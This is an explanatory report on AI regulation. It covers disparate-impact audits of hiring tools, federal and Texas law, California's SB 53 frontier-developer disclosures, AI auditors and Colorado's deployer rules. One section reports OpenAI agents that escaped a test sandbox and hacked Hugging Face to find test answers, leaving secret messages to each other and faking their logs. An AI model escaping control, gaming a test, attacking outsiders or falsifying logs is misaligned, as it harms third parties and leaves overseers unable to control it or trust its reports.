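The result of an audit depends on which measure the auditor uses. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates among all applicants. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) reviews several other measures, including "equal opportunity", which compares selection rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose 120 of the retail chain's male applicants and 84 of its female applicants were qualified, and the tool selected 90 of those men and 63 of those women. It selected 75% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it passes on equal opportunity even though it fails the four-fifths rule.

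That defence depends on how the chain decided who was qualified. If it used managers' past ratings, and the managers had marked women down, the figure of 84 is too low and the audit has the same problem as the medical school.

An audit also needs to compare the tool with the people it replaces. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that human decision-makers discriminate too, so a biased tool may still be an improvement. An employer can at least rerun a tool on the same applications with one fact changed, which it can't reliably do with a human manager.

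### Texas and the intent standard

Texas took the opposite approach to Colorado's 2024 act. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the law, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate."

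The words "by itself" leave room for a disparity to count alongside other evidence. A ratio of 0.70 together with an email in which a manager asks the vendor for fewer women would be strong evidence of intent. The ratio alone would not be enough, so an employer that bought a tool and never checked it would be hard to hold liable under this law. It is less clear whether an employer that learns of the disparity and keeps using the tool would be liable. American courts have generally found intent only when someone acts because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

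The section does not apply to insurers providing insurance if other laws on unfair discrimination already cover them. Federally insured banks count as compliant if they follow banking law.

Texas employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the state's older employment law. FindLaw's *Texas Labor Code* requires a worker to show that each practice she challenges causes the disparity, unless the parts of the decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis". In that case, a court may treat the process as one practice. This exception could suit machine-learning tools well, since their inputs often interact in ways that nobody can separate. The retail chain could therefore comply with the Texas AI act and still lose an employment case over the same tool.

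### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, it directed agencies to give such enforcement a low priority and review their pending cases, and directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, adds that the order pushed agencies to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions based on disparate impact.

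Federal agencies have followed. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has renounced disparate-impact discrimination cases. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a formal opinion that the federal guidelines on job tests rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent a rule to the White House for review. The rule would withdraw most of the EEOC's version of those guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) says the agency planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027, when Colorado's new act also takes effect. The withdrawn parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact,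 so the four-fifths rule may soon lose its main official source for private employers.

But a president can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still provides for disparate impact liability, and workers and state agencies can still bring cases. The retreat could even leave some employers worse off. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that withdrawing the guidelines removes the safe harbour for employers that validated their tests but leaves that liability in place.

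The loss of data may matter more. A separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping duties, including the duty to keep data for analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with a plan to drop the agency's annual workforce reports, this could remove the main federal requirement to collect such data about applicants. Without the data, nobody could calculate the 0.70. But federal policy is inconsistent. Several agencies that withdrew disparate-impact rules under another part of the Civil Rights Act told organisations to keep their data, because the same statistics can help prove intentional discrimination.

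### Does the test push firms to adjust by group?

The main objection to the test is that it causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The executive order argues that liability for unequal outcomes "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also complains of "race-oriented policies and practices".

This could happen at the retail chain. Its lawyers see the ratio of 0.70 and advise that defending the tool will be expensive. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* reports the Justice Department's complaint that a study validating a test under the guidelines must meet between 19 and 34 "essential" criteria. The chain could instead quietly move six of its 170 interviews from men to women. It would then select 94 men and 76 women, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 and pass the four-fifths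 rule, but six men would lose interviews because they are men.

That would itself be disparate treatment, and the 1991 amendments to Title VII specifically forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. So the law does not require this fix, but the critics reasonably worry that employers will use it anyway because it is cheap and hard to detect.

The order overstates the test's effect, though, when it says the test creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. A disparity only begins the case, and an employer with a good reason for its practice can still win. The Justice Department's remedy also looks excessive, because its opinion would let an employer defend any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". A tool that ranks 400 applications in a minute would always meet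 that standard because it is convenient, regardless of its effect on applicants.

Defenders of the test have a better answer to the problem of the six interviews, which is to change the tool rather than individual results. Different models can often predict equally well while selecting groups at different rates. Suppose one model lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment and another scores a short work sample. Both predict equally well who will still be in the job after a year, but the first selects women at 70% of the men's rate and the second at 90%. The second is a less discriminatory algorithm. The chain can use it for every applicant, and nobody's score depends on their sex.

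Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, study how lenders could look for such models. Using federal records of mortgage applications from 2021, they compare families of models, with and without race as an input. They argue that comparing families takes few resources and could supplement or replace the usual method of adjusting the settings within one model. They report that in earlier work on mortgage models, a different technique, which builds fairness into training, cut racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. Those gains are useful, but the figures come from an advocacy group's own work, and most of the disparity in approvals remains.

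Critics can reply that a firm choosing between models by comparing their results for each race is still making a decision with race in mind. In its opinion, the Justice Department objects to employers having to evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies at all. This objection has some merit, especially if a firm keeps trying models until it reaches a target ratio. Samad and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equal results between groups can mean treating similar individuals differently. But choosing a better rule for everyone is quite different from taking six interviews away from men, and an employer would have good reason to prefer the work sample even if it had never looked at the ratio.

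AI also makes the test more useful than it was in 1971. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows thinks the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An intent standard works tolerably well when a court can look for a manager's motive, but badly when the reason for a rejection lies in millions of numerical settings and the manager has never thought about it.

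Colorado's 2024 act was more exposed to the objection than Title VII is, because it also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity. Critics could say the state was restricting one kind of group preference while permitting another, and the act did draw an equal-protection claim.

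## What frontier developers must disclose

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own safety rules and to follow them. It sets no limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be. The state can act against a developer that breaks its rules, misleads people about them or never publishes them.

In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final vote, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, drew on a report that outside experts had written for the governor. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from his office, gives the report's principle as "trust, but verify". Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for independent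 audits starting in 2030, which leaves most of the verification to readers of the disclosures, whistleblowers and the attorney general.

### The framework

A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
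3. reducing the risks that those tests reveal
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
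9. making sure that its own staff carry all this out
10. managing the risks of using its models in-house, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers

Because the bill requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each item, one that never uses outside testers could probably satisfy the fifth item by saying so. Committee staff read the bill similarly, as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

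The statute also imposes stricter duties. In AGORA's copy, a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having two outside laboratories test the safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. If it releases such a model when only one laboratory has finished, it has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A rival that commits only to "consult outside experts where appropriate" could release the same model with no outside testing and still comply.

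### What the public sees and what the state sees

SB 53 requires several disclosures, and only some of them are public.

| Disclosure | Who makes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes and a justification within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
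| Summary of risks from in-house use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident that puts life in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the danger | Police or another suitable authority |

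In its report on a new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include this information in the model's system card, the technical document that most laboratories already publish at release. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

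Developers must publish a report only when they make a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or testing. A laboratory could therefore use a very capable model internally for a year to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about it. The summaries of in-house risk partly fill this gap, but the public never sees them. The same committee analysis lists this confidentiality among the late changes to the bill, an earlier version of which would have made the in-house assessments public.

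The emergency office (Cal OES) receives these summaries and the incident reports through a confidential channel, described on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators may get versions without the material that companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. This will be hard to do well because there are perhaps ten or fifteen frontier developers, so any useful description of a serious incident may identify the company.

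SB 53 also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company is not liable for a false statement it made reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition covers more than the required documents, so a company could be in breach if its chief executive told an interviewer that a model had passed a test it had failed.

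### Staff who report dangers

The act relies on employees to report what a laboratory's documents leave out, because outsiders can't see most of the laboratory's work. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

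The whistleblower protection is the only part of SB 53 that a private person can enforce in court. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The weak point of California's AI whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments removed protection from contractors, among others. An engineer who trains models and notices that someone has altered a safety test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of any statute, so "illusion" is too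 strong. But a grave danger at a laboratory may not violate any law, and then the general law would not protect an employee who reported it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. One of the models was more capable than any OpenAI had released.

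Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Nobody was hurt in the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and it is clear whether the break-in fits three of them.

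The clause on model weights covers accessing, altering or taking a frontier model's weights, but only if death or bodily injury results. The break-in injured nobody, and neither news account mentions any theft of OpenAI's weights. The clause on loss of control also requires death or injury, so it doesn't apply here, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents.

A third clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct qualified, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was too small. Nobody was hurt, so the damage to property would have had to exceed $1 billion. Stolen data could count towards that total because property includes intangible property, but neither account suggests a loss anywhere near that size. It would be a strained reading to say that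 any harm is enough once a model has done something on the list, because the risk that has to materialise is defined by its scale.

The remaining clause does not require injury or damage. It applies when a frontier model, whether or not it is on the market, uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

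Agents that falsify their own logs look deceptive, although it would matter whether they meant to mislead OpenAI's monitors or only the program that scored the test. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply, particularly once the agents left the test environment. KQED describes a broader exclusion that expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also describes reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation.

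The remaining question is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents wanted test answers and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The stronger argument seems to be that hundreds of agents had just attacked an outside company together without human direction, and the act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. The break-in was probably reportable under this clause if the falsified logs were meant to deceive OpenAI. At the least, it was a much closer case than Snow suggested in his answer, which he gave before METR published its findings about the logs in late August.

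### What people wanted changed

The emergency office defended its position by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description, because the legislature's 2025 amendments deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, but he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered the break-in.

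On 21 August, OpenAI, which had itself disclosed the break-in, asked California to toughen the act. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

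The monitoring duty would fill a gap in SB 53, which starts the 15-day reporting deadline when a developer discovers an incident but doesn't expressly require developers to look for incidents. A developer that watches its agents closely will therefore find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. Even a careful developer can be unsure when it discovered an incident. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. However, the quoted wording of the duty requires developers to monitor but does not require them to report what they find. It also covers only attacks on third parties, so it would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own research network and stopped there.

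Monitoring costs money, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, on the risk of a regulatory "moat" that protects OpenAI from newer rivals. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary. The risk depends on who would have to comply. Start-ups would be exempt if the monitoring duty applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold. However, the incident rules apply to every frontier developer, so a monitoring duty attached to them would cover even a laboratory with no sales.

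California was then in the last days of its legislative session, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The governor's spokesperson pointed out that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the act requires a yearly review only of the definitions that determine which companies are bound, not of the definition of an incident.

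The public would not have learned anything from a report to the state. California requires companies to disclose hacks in which personal data is taken, so Hugging Face could have a public duty as the victim, but OpenAI, whose models did the hacking, had none.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. The act also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee large frontier developers. California has no equivalent, since Cal OES mainly deals with fires, earthquakes and other emergencies. A specialist office is more likely to notice that a developer's framework lacks substance. The shorter deadline matters less, because it doesn't apply to an event that the developer doesn't think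 is an incident.

Illinois' SB 315 adds the yearly independent audit that California dropped, starting in 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill, describes what the Illinois auditor has to report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
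- how well the developer's internal controls work, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- who did the audit, how they did it, what they looked at and what conflicts of interest they had

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary.

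An Illinois auditor can ask for a developer's test records. If the developer promised in its framework to use two outside laboratories and used only one, the auditor should find out. This is a considerable improvement on California, where an outsider who wants to know whether a developer ran the tests it promised depends on the model report, which the developer writes.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework and does not have to judge whether two laboratories were enough, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework. A draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would have gone further by having licensed auditors assess whether the framework was adequate. Under a similar proposal from Anthropic, evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report and state whether they disagreed with its main claims.

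### Who audits the auditors

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for frontier models. In a letter opposing one of California's audit bills, several business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". That was close to the truth, though the groups had an obvious interest in saying so.

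In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and supplied the AI model they used. Mission Local reports that the research groups, METR and Redwood Research, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could look at only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI on a model from the same family as the attackers. None of this makes the findings wrong, and METR published some that were very embarrassing for OpenAI.

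California passed two laws in September 2026 that were meant to create a more independent profession of AI risk assessors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must convene working groups to identify standards, and each organisation it designates must report annually to the agency and the legislature. An earlier version would have set up a seven-member commission to write the standards, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI.

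AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the main rules for their conduct. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, take on an audit if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, or stop the auditor's own employees from blowing the whistle. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

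The agency could write regulations that clarify whether $400,000 in free credits counts as a relationship that impairs independence. A strict rule could exclude some of the best-qualified testers, since few nonprofits could pay for thorough testing of a frontier model themselves.

Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". California is therefore building an auditing profession without requiring audits, while Illinois requires them even though no established profession exists to do them. The Illinois audit duty begins a year before California's register has to open, so the first auditors may set the profession's practices before any state has checked who they are.

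### Can a developer just promise less?

The main objection to SB 53 follows from its design. If a company writes the standard it has to meet, it can write an easy one. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the act's floor amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. (His group has accused OpenAI of failing to do even that.)

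Making safety commitments enforceable could lead companies to make weaker ones. Before SB 53, a company that missed a deadline in an ambitious safety policy suffered some embarrassment, but now it may face legal action from the attorney general. Its lawyers will probably want to replace "will" with "may" in the framework and remove the numbers.

A company can also loosen its framework later. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that crosses a certain threshold, and a new model crosses it. The developer raises the threshold on Monday and releases the model on Wednesday. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish the change and a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until four weeks after the release. The attorney general might argue that the published version remains binding until the developer replaces it, but the act doesn't settle this. The model report,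 due on the day of release, must summarise the assessments made under the framework, so a careful reader might notice that something had changed.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what its competitors did. It revised the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

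SB 53 does not forbid that kind of change. If the pledge had been in Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the company would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, so "our competitors have not stopped" would presumably be enough. Even this requirement may not have covered the pledge, because it applies only to the statutory framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the scaling policy as a voluntary document. Other developers can likewise put only modest commitments in the statutory framework and keep more ambitious ones in a voluntary document. They can then drop the voluntary commitments openly, though they may not lie about them.

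Defenders of SB 53 point first to the benefits of public disclosure. Every large developer has to address the same ten matters, so a vague answer is easier to spot beside a rival's specific one. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently, so the act mostly keeps them from stopping. Disclosure also produces the evidence that stricter rules would need. The governor's expert group compared frontier AI to the tobacco industry, where companies concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. A state that doesn't yet know which tests matter can learn from what developers do.

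Events in 2026 support only part of this defence. KQED cites the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies twice a year and campaigns for stricter regulation. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines. It measures companies against the institute's criteria rather than SB 53, so it is not evidence that anyone broke the law. It does show that outsiders can tell when companies weaken published commitments. But public scrutiny doesn't seem to deter companies much, since four of the largest developers weakened their commitments anyway, probably because each worried more about competition from the other three than about criticism.

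Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its framework while claiming to follow it. Publicity alone can't prevent this because outsiders don't have the test records. But audits don't stop a company from openly adopting a weaker framework. Only a minimum standard would do that, and a legislature that set one now would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough, with less information than the companies have. That was a reasonable excuse for leaving a minimum standard out of SB 53 in 2025, but it gets weaker each year as the state has more frameworks, model reports and incidents to study.

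## What deployers owe the people they decide about

Suppose the Denver retailer is hiring for all its Colorado stores and receives 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. The vendor's tool ranks the applicants, and the retailer interviews the top 100, of whom 65 are men and 35 are women. The selection rates are 13% for men and 7% for women, a ratio of 0.54, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 hiring rounds. The tool marks people down for time out of work. Nobody at the vendor or the retailer meant to disadvantage women, and nobody has counted the results by sex.

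The applicants don't suspect anything either. The retailer rejected 93% of the women and 87% of the men, so a woman can infer almost nothing from her rejection about whether her sex mattered. Another 30 women would have got interviews if the tool had selected women at the men's rate.

### Duties under the 2024 act

Colorado's 2024 act would have made the retailer responsible for finding this gap. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this functionally a negligence standard. Hiring tools are known to disadvantage women over career breaks, so a retailer that never checked for this would have struggled to show that it took reasonable care.

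The act also set out much of what care involved. The retailer needed a risk management programme, which had to name the people and procedures it used to identify and reduce discrimination, and it had to keep the programme up to date for as long as it used the tool. At least once a year, and within ninety days of a substantial modification, it had to complete an impact assessment covering:

- the tool's purpose, benefits and intended uses
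- any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and what the retailer had done about it
- the data that went into the tool and the output that came out
- the measures the retailer used to judge the tool's performance, and the tool's known limitations
- how the retailer told people about the tool and monitored it in use

Separately, the retailer or a contractor had to review the tool every year to make sure it wasn't causing algorithmic discrimination. This review was the provision most likely to reveal the gap. The act set no minimum ratio between selection rates and didn't require the retailer to compare them, but an honest review would probably need that comparison. Many large employers already ask applicants for their sex on a voluntary form, so the calculation might take an afternoon.

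If the retailer discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general. A ratio of 0.54 would not have proved discrimination on its own, because the act covered only unlawful differences. The retailer's lawyers could have concluded that recent experience was a legitimate requirement and that there was nothing to report. Because the deadline ran from discovery, a company worried about what it might find also had a reason not to look. The duty of care and the yearly review encouraged it to look, but the attorney general would see the retailer's assessments only by asking for them.

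A deployer that met these requirements got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that it hadn't. The presumption sensibly rewarded a thorough assessment, but it could also have protected a poor one. The retailer might have written that the vendor reported no bias, signed the document and claimed the presumption, leaving the state to argue that the assessment was too thin to qualify.

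The act had a separate defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations. As Jones Walker explains, the company had to follow a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal standards institute NIST or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It also had to have caught the problem through internal review, user feedback or red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). A retailer that found the 0.54 in March and replaced the tool in April could have used this defence if it also followed such a framework.

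Even a good review might have come months after the hiring round, too late for the 30 women. But the act also gave rejected applicants some rights. The retailer had to state the principal reasons for the decision, let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if that was technically feasible. The new law has a substantial equivalent only for these rights.

### How Colorado wrote the new rules

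The Colorado Department of Law, the attorney general's department, published its first draft of the rules under SB 26-189, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August 2026. According to Mondaq, the department reviewed more than sixty comments before issuing an interim draft on 6 October.

At the hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. EPIC, a privacy organisation, also testified and, with two other advocacy groups, submitted comments asking for stronger rules.

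The department adopted final rules on 19 November. National Law Review reports that the rules keep the August draft's list of factors for deciding when human review is commercially reasonable, and that they still place the burden on the company to justify refusing it.

### The vendor's documents

From January 2027, the vendor must tell the retailer the tool's purpose, its known harmful or inappropriate uses, the categories of data used to train it, and its known limitations and risks. It must also supply instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and the information the retailer reasonably needs for its own disclosures.

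The word "known" limits these disclosures, because a vendor that has never compared men's and women's scores has no known bias to disclose. The 2024 act would have required the vendor to document how it evaluated the tool for discrimination before selling it, but the new act does not. The attorney general considered adding a similar requirement, and Ogletree Deakins reports that his office asked the public whether developers should have to disclose their testing, including their methods and results.

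The August draft didn't include that duty. Under the draft, a vendor's instructions should explain how to monitor the tool, including, as appropriate, how to collect and analyse aggregate data. A conscientious vendor might therefore tell the retailer how to calculate the 0.54, but neither the act nor the draft required the retailer to do it.

### Notice and explanation

Before the tool influences a decision about applicants, the retailer must tell them that it uses the tool. A prominent link beside the application form is enough. The notice needn't say what the tool looks for. The act gives applicants no right to opt out, so someone who dislikes automated ranking can only apply elsewhere.

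Within thirty days of rejecting an applicant, the retailer has to send her a fuller disclosure. Colorado's act requires it to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The act doesn't expressly require the reasons for the decision, although the 2024 act did. The requirement is therefore narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum suggests by listing a "right of explanation" among the consumer's rights. On a literal reading, the retailer might comply by writing, "We did not select you for interview, and we used an automated ranking to help us choose."

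In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed rules to fill this gap. The retailer's disclosure would have to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and vague references to its internal standards would not be enough. If a score was a principal reason, the retailer would have to show it to the applicant. If the tool had drawn inferences about her, the retailer would have to identify them and the data behind them. It would also have to disclose any fact that had led to automatic rejection and, if it had turned her down for incomplete information, say what was missing. National Law Review lists the same requirements in its account of the October draft.

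A company could object that the department was restoring a duty the legislature had removed. But the legislature told the department to clarify these disclosures so that people get "meaningful and understandable information", and the department could reasonably reply that describing the tool's role without saying why it ranked somebody 600th isn't very meaningful.

Under one of the August provisions, a deployer doesn't comply if it can't accurately explain how the tool influenced the decision or used the person's data. A retailer that can't get an explanation from its vendor would have to stop using the tool for covered decisions or break the rule. For some complicated models, this requirement could matter more than anything in the vendor's paperwork.

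Under the drafts, one of the 465 rejected women might receive a letter saying that an automated system ranked her application and a recruiter reviewed the ranking. It might add that she scored 58 out of 100, mainly because of a gap in recent employment and little retail experience. She could then mention the gap in her next application, or point out that she was running her sister's shop at the time. But she still wouldn't know that the tool selected men at nearly twice the rate. The August draft allowed but did not require companies to add aggregate statistics, such as the tool's five most common outputs, and its example contained nothing about sex.

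The drafts also required deployers to name the sources of the personal data they used, including particular data brokers, courts and social media companies. Crenshaw objected that the act mentions "types, categories, and sources", and that requiring categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. His reading seems wrong. "Categories" most naturally means categories of data, and a person can benefit from knowing both that the tool used her criminal record and where the record came from.

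His argument about the supply chain is stronger. Under the October draft, a deployer was presumed to know where its vendor got the data, including any broker further upstream, but the act requires the retailer to pass on only the details about the tool that the vendor supplies.

### Correcting the data

After an adverse outcome, an applicant can ask for instructions on how to see and correct the personal data behind it. This matters more for job applicants than for customers, because Colorado's general privacy law excludes people acting as job applicants or employees. The new act lifts that exclusion for the right to correct personal data.

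The right to correction covers facts, not judgements. If a background check attached another woman's conviction to the applicant's file, she can have it removed. She can't demand a higher score, since the act excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. But both drafts treated the score as personal data that she could ask to see. Crenshaw wanted to limit access to the underlying data, arguing that people could use scores to work out how a company's model operates. That worry is plausible for fraud detection, where a criminal might submit many slightly different applications, but there seems to be little danger in one applicant learning that she scored 58.

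Under the August draft, if a company had no documents to support data it got from somebody else, the consumer's word would be enough to establish that the data was wrong. The company would then have to run the decision again with the corrected data and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. The October draft added that a company without the data must, within fifteen days, give the consumer a list of every third party that holds it.

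None of this helps the women in the example, because the data on the gap in employment is correct and the tool has used it as designed.

### Human review

The act defines meaningful human review as review by someone who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider relevant, available primary evidence, understand the tool's limitations and main factors, and not "default to the system output". Crenshaw's summary of the standard, a trained person with authority to override, omits some of these requirements. Jones Walker paraphrases the last requirement as not deferring to the output, but the statutory wording leaves more room for agreement, since a reviewer who reads the whole application and reaches the tool's conclusion hasn't defaulted to it.

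The retailer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act had asked whether human review was technically feasible, a test that a retailer with one literate employee could usually meet. Under the new test, cost can be an excuse. The Colorado Department of Law proposed seven factors in August:

- the type of review required
- how much harm the decision did
- whether anyone could reverse it
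- how much a look at the primary evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical difficulty
- whether qualified reviewers were available

No single factor would decide whether a review was reasonable. The draft presumed that it was if someone had been severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, and gave the example of a management company refusing to renew a tenant's lease. Losing an interview for a shop job would probably not meet that standard, but the retailer would still have to show, with specific evidence, that it couldn't reasonably offer a review.

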